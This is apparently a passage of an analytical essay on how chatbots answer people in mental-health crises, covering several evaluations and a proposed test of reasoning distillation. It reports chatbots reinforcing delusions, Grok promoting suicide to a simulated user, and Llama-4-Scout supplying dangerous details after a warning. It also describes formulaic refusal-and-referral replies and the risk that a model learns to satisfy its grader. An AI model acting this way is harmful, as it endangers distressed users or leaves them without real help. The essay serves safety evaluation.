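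Arnaiz-Rodriguez and his co-authors point to safety training as the main cause of the ranking, which is plausible, although they compared finished models and did not vary the training. Neither size nor thinking mode explains the ranking. gpt-5-nano is the smallest model in its family and came first, while gpt-4o-mini, another compact OpenAI model, had the lowest average. Grok-4-fast gave more than five times as many harmful replies as DeepSeek-V3.2, though both answered without a reasoning trace. gpt-5-nano can reason before it answers, which may have helped, but DeepSeek's average was only 0.02 points lower with thinking off.

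The paper's abstract lists gpt-4o-mini among the models with markedly more unsafe replies, but its overall harmful rate was lower than DeepSeek's by about two replies in 6,132. Its main weakness was a stock reply apologising that it couldn't provide the help people in crisis needed and suggesting a professional. These replies typically scored 3, and 27% of its answers to suicidal messages fell in the middle of the scale. A test that counted only refusals would have rated these answers highly. The researchers found DeepSeek's replies correct but long, formal and lacking in warmth.

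Grok and Llama gave the most worrying harmful replies, often opening with a short warning and then supplying the dangerous details. For example, when a user asked how to cause ringing in someone's ears, Llama-4-Scout advised against it, then supposed that the user might want a demonstration for educational purposes and offered guidelines. Similar justifications appear in reasoning models' traces, but Llama-4-Scout doesn't write a trace, so reasoning training can't be the only source of this behaviour.

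All five models had trouble with questions that did not mention distress. One user asked whether it was possible to hurt oneself without feeling pain. When the study used gpt-4o-mini as a classifier, it labelled this message as self-harm, but when it replied as a chatbot, it treated the question as one about biology and listed reasons why an injury might not hurt.

The scores have limits. The grader, gpt-4o-mini, came within one point of the human experts' ratings 84% of the time, while the two experts came within one point of each other 95% of the time. It also graded its own replies, though it gave them the lowest average score. Some categories were very small, such as risk-taking, which had only 19 messages. Grok's harmful rate of 14% in that category represents eight replies.

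### Targeted training at OpenAI

OpenAI's October 2025 changes are better evidence of the effect of targeted training, because the company compared two versions of the same model. Clinicians wrote ideal replies to mental-health messages, analysed the model's answers and rated their safety. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in sensitive conversations, and used them both to train the default GPT-5 model and to measure the results.

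The company also expanded access to crisis lines, added reminders to take breaks, and rerouted sensitive conversations that began with other models to what it called "safer models". It didn't specify in the announcement whether these were reasoning models, so the rerouting isn't evidence that reasoning helps people in distress.

OpenAI estimated how much the share of undesired replies fell in real ChatGPT conversations, had clinicians compare the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult examples, and ran automated tests on the old and new versions of GPT-5.

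| Area | Fall in undesired replies, real conversations | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, clinicians' ratings | Desired replies, automated test: old → new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The last column best reflects the additional training because it compares two versions of GPT-5 released within a few months of each other. The rise from 27% to 92% is too large to dismiss as noise in a test of more than 1,000 conversations. But OpenAI chose the conversations, defined the desired behaviour, trained the model towards it and scored the result, so the model may have learned to meet OpenAI's definition more fully than it learned to help people.

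The clinicians' ratings are less exposed to this problem and show smaller improvements. But they can't be used to confirm the automated results directly, because their baseline is GPT-4o instead of the earlier GPT-5. The figures for real conversations may also include the effects of product changes such as the rerouting.

In October 2026, Common Sense Media, an American child-safety group, published an assessment of ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI had released in August. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, the group wrote 390 mental-health prompts, and three child psychiatrists decided that 201 of them called for a crisis response. ChatGPT for Teens gave a hotline number in 23% of those cases, compared with 33% for the version young people had used before. References to a specific medical or mental-health professional fell from 68% to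 58%.

These figures are compatible with OpenAI's, since the prompts, users and standard all differ, and a good reply might not always need a hotline number. They show that a product meant to be safer can get worse on one measure. The chatbot also gave some good answers in the same assessment. It recognised signs of physical danger after a purge and advised the user to tell their mother and see a paediatrician.

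### When a personal request looks like a writing task

Transluce, a non-profit research group, published a much broader evaluation in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 variants of models released from May 2024 to July 2026. The users showed suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges scored 14 behaviours that more than 30 clinical experts had helped define and validate.

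Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic analysed real conversations and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves, to make the simulated users more realistic. These patterns give the simulations a better basis than invention alone, but they also mean that the companies under test helped to shape the evaluation. Transluce published a template of its agreements with the companies so that others can judge its independence.

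Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped users reach human support. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 did so in 69% to 82%. Transluce could test these older models only through the developer interface (API), and they may have behaved differently in the apps most people used.

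Most of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models would still write stories or poems about suicide when details suggested that the user was writing about their own death. They also sometimes helped users write farewell notes to loved ones. Transluce rightly calls the creative writing a grey area, because a blanket refusal would turn away novelists and people who write to cope with grief. To reply well, a model has to notice the details that distinguish these users and ask about them.

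Newer models also mixed safe and unsafe behaviour in the same reply more often. Axios reports that a model might encourage a user to seek support and still write the suicide-related text they asked for. This is an improvement on older systems, which more often produced such material with no expression of concern. A judge that checks only for a crisis number would pass the reply, and one that checks only for harmful content would fail it, so a study of student models would need to record both the support offered and the harmful content.

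Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* reports that Transluce found Chinese models did worse overall, reinforcing delusions more and rarely trying to direct users to human support. DeepSeek was one of the two Chinese developers tested, yet DeepSeek-V3.2 came close to the top in Arnaiz-Rodriguez's study. The two studies may have used different DeepSeek models, but it could matter more that Arnaiz-Rodriguez used single messages and had no category for psychosis.

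Transluce notes that repeating a simulation with the same user allows comparisons between configurations of a model, so the method would suit a comparison of thinking on and off. However, Transluce's main findings compare generations of models, and apps with APIs. They don't separate the effects of thinking mode or size, or compare an open-weight student with its starting model. The decline in explicit encouragement is good evidence that chatbots have improved, but it doesn't show whether reasoning helped or hindered that improvement.

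### How a delusion grows over a hundred turns

Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested how chatbots respond when a user's delusion develops gradually. They created a simulated user called Lee, who was depressed and socially withdrawn but had no history of psychosis or mania. According to Futurism's *Certain Chatbots Vastly Worse For AI Psychosis, Study Finds*, Lee began with harmless curiosity about whether the world is a computer simulation. As the chatbot endorsed the idea, Lee came to believe it and claimed special powers over reality. The full conversation lasted more than 100 turns.

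The team sent five models a series of worrying messages under three conditions: at the start of a new conversation, after part of Lee's history, and after all of it. In one message, Lee wrote that their reflection had done something wrong and wondered whether something malevolent was in the mirror. GPT-4o accepted the idea instead of questioning it.

The researchers rated GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro Preview high in risk and low in safety. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant did better. IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* reports that Grok promoted suicide to a simulated user, while Claude urged the user to log off and GPT-5.2 declined to draft a letter based on the user's delusion.

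Again, whether a model reasoned before answering did not predict how safe it was. GPT-5.2 Instant, which answers without long reasoning, was one of the two safer models, while Gemini 3 Pro, which reasons first, was among the riskier ones. A comparison of five models from four developers can't show that reasoning makes no difference, but any benefit was evidently too small to outweigh the other differences between the models.

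A single-message test covers only the first of the three conditions. In a new conversation, a model can respond cautiously to the strange claim about the mirror without contradicting anything it has written. After a hundred turns, the model's input also includes its own earlier replies. If those replies endorsed the simulation theory, agreeing about the mirror is the most consistent way to continue, and a safe answer has to contradict them. Expert ratings of counselling replies and most refusal tests don't include this pressure to stay consistent.

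*DelusionEval* (2026), a test based on real episodes of psychological harm, found that longer conversation histories substantially increased the rate of harmful responses, and that larger or newer models did not consistently show fewer of the behaviours linked to delusions. Transluce's comparison of generations was more encouraging. The results may differ because real histories are harder for models than simulated ones, or because the two studies compared different models. Either way, a newer release date does not establish that a model is safe in long conversations.

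OpenAI also estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations that it had selected because they were likely to produce failures. The result is strong for requests about self-harm or suicide, but it comes from the company's own examples, and the Lee study concerns a slower change in what the user believes.

A model can fail in a long conversation by withdrawing from the user, even if it never agrees with anything dangerous. Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* describes a test in which the user revealed seven risk factors, one after another, to OLMo-2-32b. The model became less engaged as the disclosures accumulated. Sentio tested only five of the 5,040 possible orders, so the result may not hold for others. Because OLMo-2-32b is an open model, researchers can examine its internals for the cause, which they can't do with most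 commercial chatbots.

### What released products can't reveal

None of these evaluations isolates the effect of distillation, mainly because developers disclose little about how they train commercial models. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained gpt-5-nano, which may have learned partly from a larger model's reasoning traces. If so, its good result would show that a distilled model can respond well in a crisis, but not whether distillation helped, did no harm, or did harm that later safety training repaired.

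Comparing gpt-4o-mini with gpt-5-nano can't show whether reasoning distillation changes how a chatbot responds to people in crisis. The models were released more than a year apart and probably differ in pretraining data, architecture, reasoning and safety training. Turning thinking off in one model can't show this either, because the trained weights stay the same.

Products also add filters and system prompts, which are hidden instructions from the developer. Anthropic told Axios that it uses classifiers to recognise signs of crisis and show support in real time. Cantor, Huang and colleagues note in *Suicide-Related Responses from AI Chatbots through Consumer-Facing Interfaces and APIs* that consumer apps may contain safety controls that direct API access lacks. Transluce found that models were not generally safer in the apps than through the API, apart from the apps' banners listing support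 services. API tests are therefore more informative about the apps than the missing controls might suggest, but they don't show how the models were trained.

Hosted models also change without notice. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit published in 2026, ran 20-turn conversations about mania, psychosis, conspiracies and similar subjects with GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the ChatGPT app and the API. GPT-5's behaviour through the API reversed completely between August and October. A researcher who tested one product in August and another in October could mistake such a change for a difference between the products. A model run from downloaded weights does not change unless someone modifies it.

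### A paired test for distress

A direct test of distillation could compare s1.1-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B, each with the chat model it started from. Anyone with enough computing power can run all four models without filters, using the same system prompt and the same length limit on the final answer, excluding the reasoning trace.

Both models in a pair would answer the same mix of open disclosures, hints of a crisis, and harmless messages that resemble them. Some of these messages could come from Arnaiz-Rodriguez's study, since ELLIS Alicante's *Mental Health Crisis Benchmark and Response Evaluation Datasets* provides them with human ratings of replies. Clinicians would add cases of psychosis, mania and emotional dependence, which the six categories don't cover.

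Tests of long conversations need two versions. In the first, both models receive an identical history and write only the next reply, so any difference comes from the models. In the second, each model talks to a simulated user from the beginning, so its mistakes can accumulate, as they did with Lee. This version shows whether a small initial difference between the models grows.

Clinicians would read the final answers without knowing which model wrote them. They would record separately whether the model refused, noticed the risk, asked about safety or pointed to help, and gave dangerous information, as well as how the reply sounded. A second group would check the traces for excuses and harmful details, because clinicians who saw the traces could easily guess which model was the student.

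The student would answer with and without its trace. Let p_start be the share of messages with signs of risk that the starting model handles well, and let p_off and p_on be the student's shares without and with a trace. The total change then splits into two parts:

$$p_{\text{on}} - p_{\text{start}} = (p_{\text{off}} - p_{\text{start}}) + (p_{\text{on}} - p_{\text{off}})$$

The first bracket measures how training changed the student's direct answers, and the second measures what writing a trace adds. Suppose the starting model handles 80% of these messages well, while the student handles 70% well without a trace and 76% with one. Training has then lowered the success rate of direct answers by 10 points, and the trace recovers six of them. The split is only approximate, because a student that learned always to write a trace may answer awkwardly when the software stops it from writing one.

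Any fine-tuning can change behaviour, so even a clear difference between the two models would not prove that reasoning traces caused it. Researchers would have to train four more copies of the starting model: one on mathematical traces, one on the same problems with short answers, one on ordinary conversation, and one on traces about people's feelings. They should use about the same number of tokens for each copy and repeat each run with several random seeds. The mathematical traces would be the likely cause if only the copy trained on them got worse at noticing hints, but if all four copies got worse, the cause would more likely be fine-tuning itself.

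The number of messages depends on how rare the behaviour is. For a paired comparison with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a rough formula is

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,p_d}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the difference between the models and p_d is the share of messages on which one model succeeds and the other fails. If the models disagree on 15% of messages and the student does five points worse overall, about 470 messages are enough. If the student gives harmful replies to 1% of messages instead of 0.5%, and the models disagree on 1.5%, the test needs about 4,700. Arnaiz-Rodriguez's study contained 139 messages about self-harm. A first paired test could therefore measure missed hints with a manageable number of clinicians, but it would probably be too small to detect a change in the rarest and most dangerous replies.
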